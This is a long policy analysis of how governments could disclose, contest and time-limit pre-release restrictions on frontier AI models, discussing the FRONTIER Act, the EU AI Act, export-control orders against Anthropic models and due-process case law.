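| Rules and thresholds | Developers could aim just below the line, and adversaries would learn roughly what worries the government. | Publish before the rule applies. |
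| Existence of a decision | Usually slight, though it can hint at what a model can do. | Publish at once, with a short delay in rare cases. |
| Reasons | Depends on the detail. "It can attack industrial software" is fairly safe, but naming the flaw is not. | Publish in general terms, and give the company and a reviewer the rest. |
| Test results | An overall score reveals little. A single result may expose a flaw that nobody has fixed. | Publish scores, and hold back specific findings until someone fixes the flaw. |
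| Test content | Serious. Attackers could copy the methods, and developers could train on the answers. | Keep secret while the test is in use. |

The existence of a decision is harder to classify than it looks, as a dispute about encryption showed in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Neither company will publish its methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). This secrecy is easy to defend, because the weaknesses are mathematical and the remedy is to move to different encryption, which even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first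 half of 2027 to do for their own systems.

A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of research and had "rejected or pulled back several models" without saying so publicly. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he thought officials had handled the encryption problem well. On 8 December the National Security Agency (NSA) disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

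Announcing such a request in the summer would have told foreign governments that the research was promising, so delaying the announcement by some months was probably justified. It is much harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing how many models the government had rejected. Silence also does harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets.

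### The dispute over the August framework

In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing models before release, which it never planned to publish. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Fortune (2026) suggested that the secrecy might weaken public confidence in the government's ability to vet powerful models, especially so soon after the Hugging Face incident. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the document published.

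The White House declined to explain itself to Axios, so the fullest statement of its reasons comes from the lawsuit by Protect Democracy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details of the government's reply of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. They supplied an index that describes each record without revealing it:

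- The framework itself runs to seven pages. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges that protect internal advice.
- Another 28 records identify the "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release. For these the government cited national security, the same law and commercial confidentiality, because the names came from companies' customer lists.
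- The last record is a draft of the June executive order, which the government offered as the document on its legal authority. It cited only the privileges for internal and legal advice.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the partners' names, because a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show attackers whom to target. It is weakest for the legal authority. The government did not claim that disclosing the draft order would endanger security, and it could name the law it relies on in one sentence without releasing any lawyer's advice. The framework is in between, because its seven pages could contain details that help an adversary but probably also contain definitions and deadlines that would not.

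The AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

1. What makes a model covered? She wants the government to publish the types of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the procedure.
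2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? She would set a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds.
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria? She counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and no published criteria.
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? It would need a written explanation, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
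5. What will the public learn, and when? She asks for prompt notice of any restriction, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government has published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which its rules apply, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The comparison is good but not exact, because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a developer can learn little from a threshold defined as a score on a test it has never seen. Officials could help by publishing old versions of the test once they replace them, so that developers could estimate their scores.

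Answering the first three questions would reveal hardly any secrets. An analysis from the Cato Institute similarly accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone mount a cyberattack, but finds no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. Publishing that definition would also let outsiders check the NSA's director, who has unusual power. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it.

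### Secrecy that the public can judge

The political theorist Dennis Thompson offered a general approach to this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that citizens would support fail if officials carry them out in the open. Thompson concluded that officials may keep a policy or process secret only if the decision to keep it secret is public. For instance, a city council can debate in the open whether the police should use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates. Citizens then know what kind of thing officials are hiding and can object to the reasons for hiding it.

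By this principle, the classified benchmark for AI models does better than the framework around it. Trump announced in his executive order that the benchmark would be classified, so critics could challenge that choice from the start. Nobody announced or defended the decision to keep the framework secret, and the public learned the official reasons for it only because a nonprofit sued.

Thompson's principle would achieve little if "national security" counted as a sufficient public justification, because officials could give that reason for withholding anything. The justification has to be specific enough to dispute. "We are withholding the partners' names because hackers would target them" meets that standard, since a critic can reply that this is no reason to withhold the selection criteria, which don't identify anyone.

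### Publishing in layers

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply much the same idea to individual decisions. An independent supervisor would read the full record of each decision. The public would get a summary confirming that the record exists and stating who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. The supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object without risking their career. Anything withheld from the summary would be withheld for a stated reason and period. Classification could cover a record's content but never its existence, even for military programmes.

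The government's index in the Protect Democracy case shows how much even this minimum can reveal. Without disclosing any of the framework's text, the index confirmed that the document exists, that it is dated 31 July and that the government relies partly on ordinary legal privilege to keep it secret. But it took a request, a lawsuit and 84 days to get the index. Under the rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, officials would have published something like it without being asked.

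The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has more precise rules. Within 30 days of receiving a verifier's regular report, a very large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or privacy. The public copy must describe and justify the redactions. If the under secretary for AI security, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the under secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the full report in private.

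Requiring a justification for each cut improves on a blacked-out page, but the review has weaknesses. Only those officials can request it, so a scientist who suspects that a developer has hidden an embarrassing result has to persuade one of them to act. "Risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover the safeguards that readers most want to assess. When the commerce secretary redacts his own stop order, he must describe and justify the cuts, but the bill does not provide for anyone to review them.

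The bill also exempts verifiers' reports and their supporting material from freedom-of-information requests once the government holds them. Ordinarily, a requester can sue, the agency has to justify withholding the record, and a judge can read it in private. The exemption removes that check. Because the bill obliges developers to give verifiers access, there is less need to encourage sharing by guaranteeing that a court cannot release their secrets by mistake. Existing law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and classified material, so the blanket exemption mostly protects documents that are neither, and Congress could drop it without exposing anything dangerous.

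### Delay, cleared experts and legislators

Some information is dangerous only for a while, and it is better to publish it late than never. Google's Project Zero, a security team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A pacing regime could likewise hold back a test result until the owners of the vulnerable software had fixed it, but set a date for publishing the result even if they hadn't.

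The FRONTIER Act lets some developers delay publishing a risk report without setting a final date. A developer that, for security reasons, supplies a new model only under confidentiality agreements can postpone its public risk report until it first supplies the model without them. The under secretary receives the report immediately, but if the model stays confidential, the public never sees it. However, one fixed period won't suit every case. For example, a method of breaking an encryption system stays dangerous long after the system is replaced, because someone who recorded private messages years ago could still decrypt them.

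Experts with security clearances can examine secret evidence and publish conclusions that the public can understand without seeing it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent US agency, did this in January 2014 for the NSA's mass collection of telephone records. Officials had credited surveillance programmes with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. After studying the classified files, the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the mass collection the following year.

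The board's later history shows how fragile such arrangements can be. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, which left it with too few to issue new reports in the board's name. Cleared reviewers of AI models would need fixed terms and protection against losing their clearance for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. (Evaluators working inside the laboratories face a similar difficulty, because their agreements let companies redact some of what they publish.)

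Legislators can also receive secrets on the public's behalf. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would send four congressional committees a copy of any stop order within three days, unclassified as far as possible, and a report every six months on his use of the power. This matters most for provisional orders, which could last up to 45 days and which, unlike final orders, he would not have to publish. If he let one lapse, the committees might be the only outsiders who knew about it. He would not have to tell them when a verifier referred an imminent danger and he decided to do nothing, although state attorneys general who opt in would receive the referral. The bill should require him to report inaction as well.

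A legislator who knows a secret may not be able to do much with it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted its surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was, and the public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the telephone programme.

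### Advisers to the surveillance court

Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved that interpretation after hearing only from the government. Congress responded in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 by requiring the court to maintain a panel of at least five outside advisers who are eligible for security clearances. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate.

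In a typical year the judges appoint advisers in no more than a handful of cases, while deciding hundreds of applications. But the advisers have sometimes changed the result. In 2018 they challenged the FBI's rules for searching through messages that the government had collected without individual warrants. They argued that agents searching for an American's information should write down, before reading the results, why they expected the search to be justified. The court found the FBI's rules inadequate and agreed with the advisers on this point. An appeals court upheld part of the ruling the next year, and the FBI changed its procedures.

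Critics object that the advisers usually deal with questions of law, while some of the worst failures have been about facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's election campaign. No outside adviser took part in those cases. Advisers also cannot appeal on their own authority or demand whatever evidence they want. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to widen their role and access, but the measure did not become law.

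This limitation is important for AI because disputes about a model will often be about facts, such as whether it found the flaw unaided or whether the test measured what officials thought it did. An adviser who could argue about the meaning of "imminent" but could not rerun the test would miss most mistakes.

### Special advocates in the United Kingdom

British special advocates have a more adversarial role. They are security-cleared barristers who represent a person in hearings that he and his own lawyers cannot attend. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, and in 2013 it allowed secret hearings in civil cases generally. The government and other parties applied for such hearings about ten times a year over the next five years.

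Special advocates often persuade ministers or judges to move evidence from the secret file to the open one, and occasionally they expose a serious error. In 2006, one who happened to be acting in two terrorism cases noticed that the Home Office's secret evidence about a passport in one case contradicted its evidence in the other. Separate lawyers, each bound to secrecy, would probably never have found out. A pacing regime could make such comparisons deliberately by having one reviewer see the evidence on every developer. That reviewer could have checked Anthropic's complaint in June that rival models with the same ability as Fable 5 stayed on sale.

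Some of the harshest critics of the system work in it. In 2011, 57 of the 69 special advocates called secret hearings "inherently unfair" in a joint response to the government's plans. Their main difficulty is that once they have read the secret evidence, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. If the evidence is that he met a terrorist in a certain café, they cannot ask him where he was that day without that permission.

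The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, partly addressed this in 2009. It ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which could impose a long daily curfew, had to be told enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. The government could still use secret evidence, but it had to disclose that much or give up the order, and ministers withdrew some orders rather than reveal more.

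A developer is in a better position than a terrorism suspect because it built the model and often knows more about the evidence than the government does. Most secrecy will therefore keep evidence from the public rather than from the developer. But the developer's position is close to the suspect's when officials rely on a classified benchmark or on intelligence about who plans to steal the model. An advocate who could not question the developer's engineers would then struggle to explain why a result was misleading. The government could solve much of this problem by giving a few of those engineers security clearance, which it can seldom do for a terrorism suspect.

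### One decision, three notices

Suppose a published rule bars the general release of any model that, without human help, completes at least five of ten simulated break-ins. A new model completes seven. In two of them it uses an unknown flaw in software that runs water-treatment plants. An official bars its release for 30 days and issues three notices:

| | The public | The company | A cleared reviewer |
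|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model's name, the official's name, the restriction and its end date. | The same, plus the exact limits on internal use and early access. | The same, plus the internal advice and any dissent. |
| Grounds | Seven of ten break-ins, against a limit of five. | Which seven, with a log of what the model did. | The whole test and the method of scoring. |
| What is missing | Details of a flaw in industrial software, withheld until someone fixes it or for 90 days at most. | Intelligence about who might use the flaw, in summary only. | Nothing. |
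| Way out | A score below five with the company's safeguards switched on. | The date of a new test and some practice tasks. | Authority to order a further test. |
| Equal treatment | How many rival models took the same test, and how many reached the limit. | The same. | Every rival's results. |

Critics could use the public notice to challenge the rule, and it would not help anyone attack a water plant. A statistician could object that ten tasks are too few. A model that succeeds at only 40% of such tasks in general would complete five or more of the ten about 37% of the time, so the rule will catch quite a few models that are less capable than the ones it is meant to catch. She could ask for a test of 50 tasks without seeing any of them.

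Requiring the notice to state the conditions for a model's return would have been especially useful in June, because Lutnick would have had to say whether Fable 5's return depended on fixing the jailbreak, securing the government's own systems, or both.

The reviewer would publish a short opinion within two weeks on whether the evidence supports the order, only a narrower one, or neither. The official could keep the order in force despite an unfavorable opinion, but would have to state publicly that he was overriding the reviewer.

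Code-breaking would be a harder case, because even the general notice could point an adversary towards the discovery. The official could then ask to delay the public notice for up to 60 days. The reviewer would have to agree in writing, and the congressional committees would still learn of the order on the first day. If the reviewer refused, the official would have to publish the notice or withdraw the order, the same choice British ministers faced in 2009.

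## Appeal routes: how a decision to stop, or not to stop, can be contested

The cleared reviewer in that example could find an order unjustified but could not lift it. An appeal goes to someone who can. How much it protects anyone depends on who may bring it, what evidence the reviewer may examine, which side has to prove its case, whether the order stays in force during the appeal, and how soon a ruling comes. Timing matters more for frontier models than in most regulation, because a model may be obsolete by the time its developer wins an appeal that takes a year.

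### Export law and the order of June 2026

Most US agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets people harmed by a decision ask a court to set it aside as unlawful or "arbitrary". Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's export-control work from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. The two exceptions cover penalties for breaking the rules, so they did not help Anthropic, which had obeyed. According to the National Academies, Congress had already exempted the department from APA review in the export law of 1979.

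This left Anthropic with few ways to contest the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's regulations generally allow an appeal to the undersecretary in charge of export controls, but Lutnick had signed the letter himself, so the undersecretary would have been reviewing his own superior's decision. Two kinds of claim survive the exemption in court. One is that an official went far outside the powers Congress gave him. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) offers some support for this claim, since the department had regularly used such private letters to stop particular shipments of chips to China, but had never issued one this broad. Such claims seldom succeed, though, and the Supreme Court compared them to "a Hail Mary pass" in 2025.

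The other kind of claim is constitutional. Anthropic could have argued that the government had taken something from it without due process, or had punished it for its public quarrel with the Pentagon. It negotiated instead.

One of Anthropic's customers, the Californian legal-software company Legion LegalTech, did sue. It filed its case in Washington on 23 June, 11 days into the order. Legion had lost access to the models along with everyone else, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. It claimed that the order exceeded the export-control statute, an emergency-powers law and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The exemption would have been an obstacle to the APA claim, but no judge had to decide, because Legion dropped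 the case once the government lifted the controls. The order had lasted 18 days, too short a time for an ordinary lawsuit to get properly under way. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, complained that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

### The right to see and answer the evidence

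The leading case on due process in security decisions is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, near a Navy training area. A committee of agencies that reviews foreign investment found a security threat, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the judges held that such a bar does not block constitutional claims without clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant it to. Lawfare notes that they found no sign of that intention in the text or the legislative history.

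They then ruled that Ralls had not received due process. According to the National Law Review, they required the government, at a minimum, to tell the affected party about the official action, give it the unclassified information behind the decision, and let it rebut that information. The ruling was narrow. Ralls had not asked the judges to decide whether its wind farms threatened security, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek* points out, and classified evidence stayed secret. Ralls settled the following year without a court ruling on the threat.

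The same court applied the rule again in August 2026, to a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the court that Hesai should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before the listing became final. Officials can postpone that step only if they show specifically how early notice would damage security. The government argued that the omission was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result. Garcia rejected this because nobody can know what a company would have said if it had been allowed to reply. But Hesai had sued in May 2024, and by the time it won 27 months later, the Pentagon had listed it again.

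Nine days after that ruling, Anthropic won its case against the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation relied on a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, which the government did not dispute. The company could have corrected the mistake early with a letter, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. Lin ruled that officials had denied Anthropic due process and retaliated against it for criticising them.

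In June, the same argument would probably have failed for the first few days, because a model that officials considered dangerous was already on the market. That is much closer to a real emergency than the Pentagon's dispute over contract terms. But urgency can only postpone a hearing, and officials who reportedly had time to ask for a pause beforehand also had time to send Anthropic some evidence.

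Anthropic's other case against the Pentagon went the opposite way. Anthropic had challenged a parallel designation, made under a different statute, directly in the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case, weighing what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to manage its AI supply during a war. They ruled for the government on 25 September, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Two courts reached opposite results in the same dispute, so a developer that relies on the Constitution alone is taking a considerable risk, and a pacing statute should spell out the right of appeal.

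### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) does spell it out in its section on emergency orders, which begins with protections that apply before any order exists. The commerce secretary must normally give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. He can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent, but he must explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards. In June, such a rule would have let Anthropic try to fix the jailbreak before losing the model.

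He can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and his main reasons. If he has published methods for judging the risk, he must also attach a technical assessment that applies them. The section doesn't require him to publish any methods, which weakens this last duty.

The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must hand over all the information he relied on. This goes further than *Ralls* because the clause makes no exception for classified material, though officials would surely resist reading it that way. The secretary also bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for temporarily suspending a contractor, where it means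 enough information to support a reasonable belief. The main defect is that the secretary, or a hearing officer he picks, judges the secretary's own order.

Independent review comes only after a final order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. has exclusive jurisdiction. It must set a schedule within ten days and move as quickly as possible, but it has no deadline for ruling. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge decides otherwise. Ordinarily, a judge can suspend a decision if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. Read literally, the bill allows a suspension only if the judge has already found the order unlawful, which makes quick relief hard to get.

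The bill also leaves a gap in judicial review, because no court may review a provisional order until a final order follows it. If the secretary stops a company for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, no court would examine it. He could not repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days is two and a half times as long as Anthropic's models were off the market, and would be long enough to spoil a product launch or punish a critic. The bill preserves lawsuits claiming that the section itself is unconstitutional, but it doesn't clearly preserve a claim that a particular order was retaliation. *Ralls* might not help, because the bill's bar on review is unusually explicit. A one-sentence amendment allowing constitutional challenges to any order from the first day would close the gap.

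If officials bypass these orders and use another law against an imminent catastrophic risk, the restriction is unenforceable and the developer can go to court at once. In June, that would have let Anthropic go to court despite the exemption in export law.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the stakes are lower. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold, and can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as a systemic risk and the developer takes on extra safety duties, but it can keep selling the model. Making the developer prove its case seems fair when losing means more paperwork and testing, but the same rule would be much harsher if losing meant a shutdown.

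A developer whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission says no, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. These intervals are poorly suited to AI models, since a company may have replaced the model before it is allowed to ask.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, except in urgent cases. After the decision, the developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it on request, and a full ruling usually takes more than a year. The European system gives a developer more stages at which to object than the American bill does,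 and access to an outside court from the start, but both are slow.

### Prior restraint and the limits of judges

Some critics object to any regime in which a developer needs official approval before releasing a model. Their strongest argument in American law is that such a requirement is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts treat such orders with great suspicion. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required him to get an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants lacked adequate safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question was never settled.

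It is also unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) resembles publishing source code. Selling access to a model that can break into computers looks more like selling a tool. An order to stop training a model, or to stop using it internally, restricts hardly any expression. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against rules on publishing weights and research, and fairly weak against the measures aimed at recursive self-improvement.

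A regime can guard against losing this argument without giving up much. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that any restraint before a court ruling be brief, that the ruling come promptly, and that the censor go to court and carry the burden of proof there. The FRONTIER Act meets only the first of these requirements. The secretary never has to justify an order in court, and the developer cannot challenge the order there while it is provisional.

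Another objection is that judges will defer to the agency so much that an appeal achieves nothing. Since 2024 federal judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves, so a court would decide what "imminent" means. But they still defer on technical predictions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and nearly every decision about a frontier model depends on such predictions. A developer is more likely to win by showing that the secretary ignored evidence, or spared a rival's model with the same ability, than by arguing that he overestimated the danger.

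Some deference is justified, but how much depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose letting a dangerous model proceed is *R* times as bad as stopping a safe one. To minimise expected harm, a reviewer should uphold the order whenever the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". If a missed danger is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. Stopping a safe model for many months does more harm than stopping it briefly, so *R* might fall to 3, which would raise the threshold to 25%. The proof required should therefore increase with the length of the stop.

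A 5% threshold would make it easy for an official acting in bad faith to justify a stop, because almost any frontier model might meet it. The reviewer also has to ask whether the evidence is specific to this model, since evidence that would justify stopping every developer cannot explain an order against only one. In the Pentagon case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

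Judges are badly placed to weigh technical evidence on their own. The United Kingdom's Competition Appeal Tribunal offers a model. A lawyer usually presides, and the other members can be economists or accountants. An AI tribunal could have two engineers sit with a judge, and it could have the right to rerun tests itself. A regular court would then review the tribunal's reading of the law.

### Challenging a refusal to act

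Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can ask for a hearing or for an order to be lifted, but nobody can ask for an order to be imposed. If a verifier warns the commerce secretary of an imminent catastrophe, he can do nothing, and the relevant section of the Act doesn't require him to answer the verifier.

General American law offers little help to people contesting a decision not to stop a model. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Challengers also need standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. In 2024 the court rejected a case by doctors who objected to looser rules on an abortion drug, because the rules had not injured the doctors themselves. A scientist who thinks a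 model is dangerous would be in much the same position, as would a member of the public facing a one-in-a-thousand risk that everybody else faces. A smaller developer that loses sales to a wrongly approved rival has a better claim to standing, although its real complaint is commercial.

General rules are easier to contest than individual refusals. The bill makes the under secretary for AI security follow the APA's ordinary procedure for regulations, under which anyone can petition for a new rule. Courts sometimes review a refusal to make one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a group of states and others forced the environmental regulator to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, but the ruling came eight years after the first petition. A scientist could use this route to seek stricter testing requirements, but it would be far too slow for a model due out next week.

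Outsiders have more rights in nuclear licensing, at least on paper. The Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to anyone whose interest a licensing decision may affect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally presumed that people living within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor qualify. Its long-standing rules have given petitioners 60 days to request a hearing and required them to identify a specific dispute and support it with facts or expert opinion. Once a plant is running, anyone can petition the staff to suspend its licence and receive a written answer. But the petitioner can't appeal a refusal to the commissioners, and courts have generally declined to review refusals.

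The commission also decides whom to admit to its hearings. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, by six to three, that Texas and a local landowner could not challenge a licence for a nuclear waste store because they had not been parties to the commission's proceeding. The commission had refused to admit the landowner. An agency can therefore limit who may sue it by deciding who may join its hearings.

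Two features of the nuclear system don't carry over to AI. The first is the 60-day filing period, since Trump's June order lets the government examine a model for only 30 days. The second is the use of distance to limit who can petition, since a released model can affect anyone with an internet connection, wherever they live. Without some other filter, the decision-maker will receive more petitions than it can handle.

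In the EU, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. Scientists outside the panel have to persuade its members to send one. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. It allows the Commission to use its powers to demand documents and test the model, but doesn't require it to. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file a complaint about that model's developer. If the Commission does nothing, a private person can rarely challenge this in the EU courts unless the decision would have been addressed to them.

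A qualified alert is a better trigger than the FRONTIER Act's referral in one respect, because the developer does not pay the people who send it. Neither carries a duty to reply. A pacing statute could require the decision-maker to answer any alert from, say, three panel members within 14 days, with published reasons, and to do the same for a petition from a smaller developer or a public-interest group if one panel member endorses it. Silence would count as a refusal. The petitioners could then appeal to the tribunal, which could send the refusal back for a fresh decision but could not order a stop itself, because that would let a few unelected experts stop a model through an appeal.

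### An appeal that ends before the order does

Both kinds of appeal need deadlines. For a 45-day provisional order, the table compares the FRONTIER Act's timetable with one designed to finish before the order expires. It assumes that the secretary and the developer each use all the time the bill allows, that the secretary makes the order final on day 40, and that the developer sues the same day.

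| Day | A timetable that finishes in time | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect. The developer receives the reasons and the unclassified evidence. | The provisional order takes effect. |
| 3 | The developer appeals, and the tribunal receives the full record. | |
| 7 | The tribunal decides whether to narrow the order for now. | |
| 10 | | Last day to request a hearing. |
| 14 | An independent team finishes rerunning the disputed tests. | |
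| 21 | The tribunal upholds, narrows or lifts the order. | |
| 24 | Last day for either side to go to court. | |
| 38 | The court rules. | |
| 40 | | The secretary decides the hearing and issues a final order. |
| 45 | The order lapses. | |
| 50 | | The court must have set a schedule. |
| 130 | | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it. |
| 211 to 240 | | The court rules, at the pace of Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon. |

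Anthropic filed both of those cases on 9 March. Lin took 171 days to reach her judgment, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days even after agreeing to expedite. At that pace the secretary would have had to renew his order once or twice before any court ruled on it. (Lin had, however, blocked the Pentagon's measures provisionally within weeks, which is the kind of relief the bill restricts.)

Fourteen days is very little time for a court, but judges have worked faster. In June 1971 the government sued to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the case went through two lower courts and the Supreme Court in 15 days. The dissenting justices complained bitterly about the haste, and they had a point, since nobody had properly examined the documents. The tribunal's three weeks are meant to prevent this by giving the judges a finished technical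 record, so that they have only the law to settle.

In this timetable the order stays in force during an appeal, so appealing does not prolong dangerous work unless the tribunal or the court makes a mistake. The usual objection, that litigation would let dangerous work continue, would be true if an appeal suspended the order, because every developer would appeal and could then run its model for up to 38 days. A developer that was wrongly stopped would get its model back after 21 days instead of 45. The ruling on day 7 could reduce the damage further by exempting low-risk uses. For example, The Next Web reports that the export order in June cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. A tribunal could have restored that access within a week.

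A refusal to act should also stand by default while it is under appeal. If a petition automatically froze a release, a rival could hold up any model by paying a filing fee. Publishing a model's weights is the exception, because nobody can recall them. When an alert or an appeal concerns weights, the developer should have to keep them private until the court has ruled, even if the tribunal has already ruled in the developer's favor.

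Even a fast appeal would occupy scarce engineers, who cannot monitor other laboratories during the weeks they spend explaining an order to a tribunal. A rich developer could contest everything to exhaust them. The FRONTIER Act sensibly addresses part of this problem by letting the secretary, after refusing to lift an order, summarily reject a new request that contains no new facts. A tribunal could apply the same rule to repeated appeals and to repeated petitions from the other side.

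## Sunset clauses: how restrictions and powers end

A developer that loses its appeal, or does not bring one, still needs to know when the order will end. A sunset clause ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. A pacing regime must set four things: how long a single stop order lasts, the date by which officials must review a threshold, how long the statute lasts, and the conditions that end a restriction early. For each, the law must specify who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

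### The FRONTIER Act's clocks

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, puts short limits on orders and none on the power to issue them.

| Clock | Length | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional stop order | 45 days at most | The commerce secretary, by issuing a final order | The order lapses. |
| Final stop order | 90 days | The secretary, by making a new finding | The order lapses. |
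| Early end of an order | Until the developer meets the conditions or the danger passes | The secretary, by lifting the order | The order runs to its last day. |
| Coverage thresholds | Review at least every two years | The under secretary for AI security | The old threshold stays. |
| The Act itself | No expiry date | Congress, by repealing it | The power continues. |

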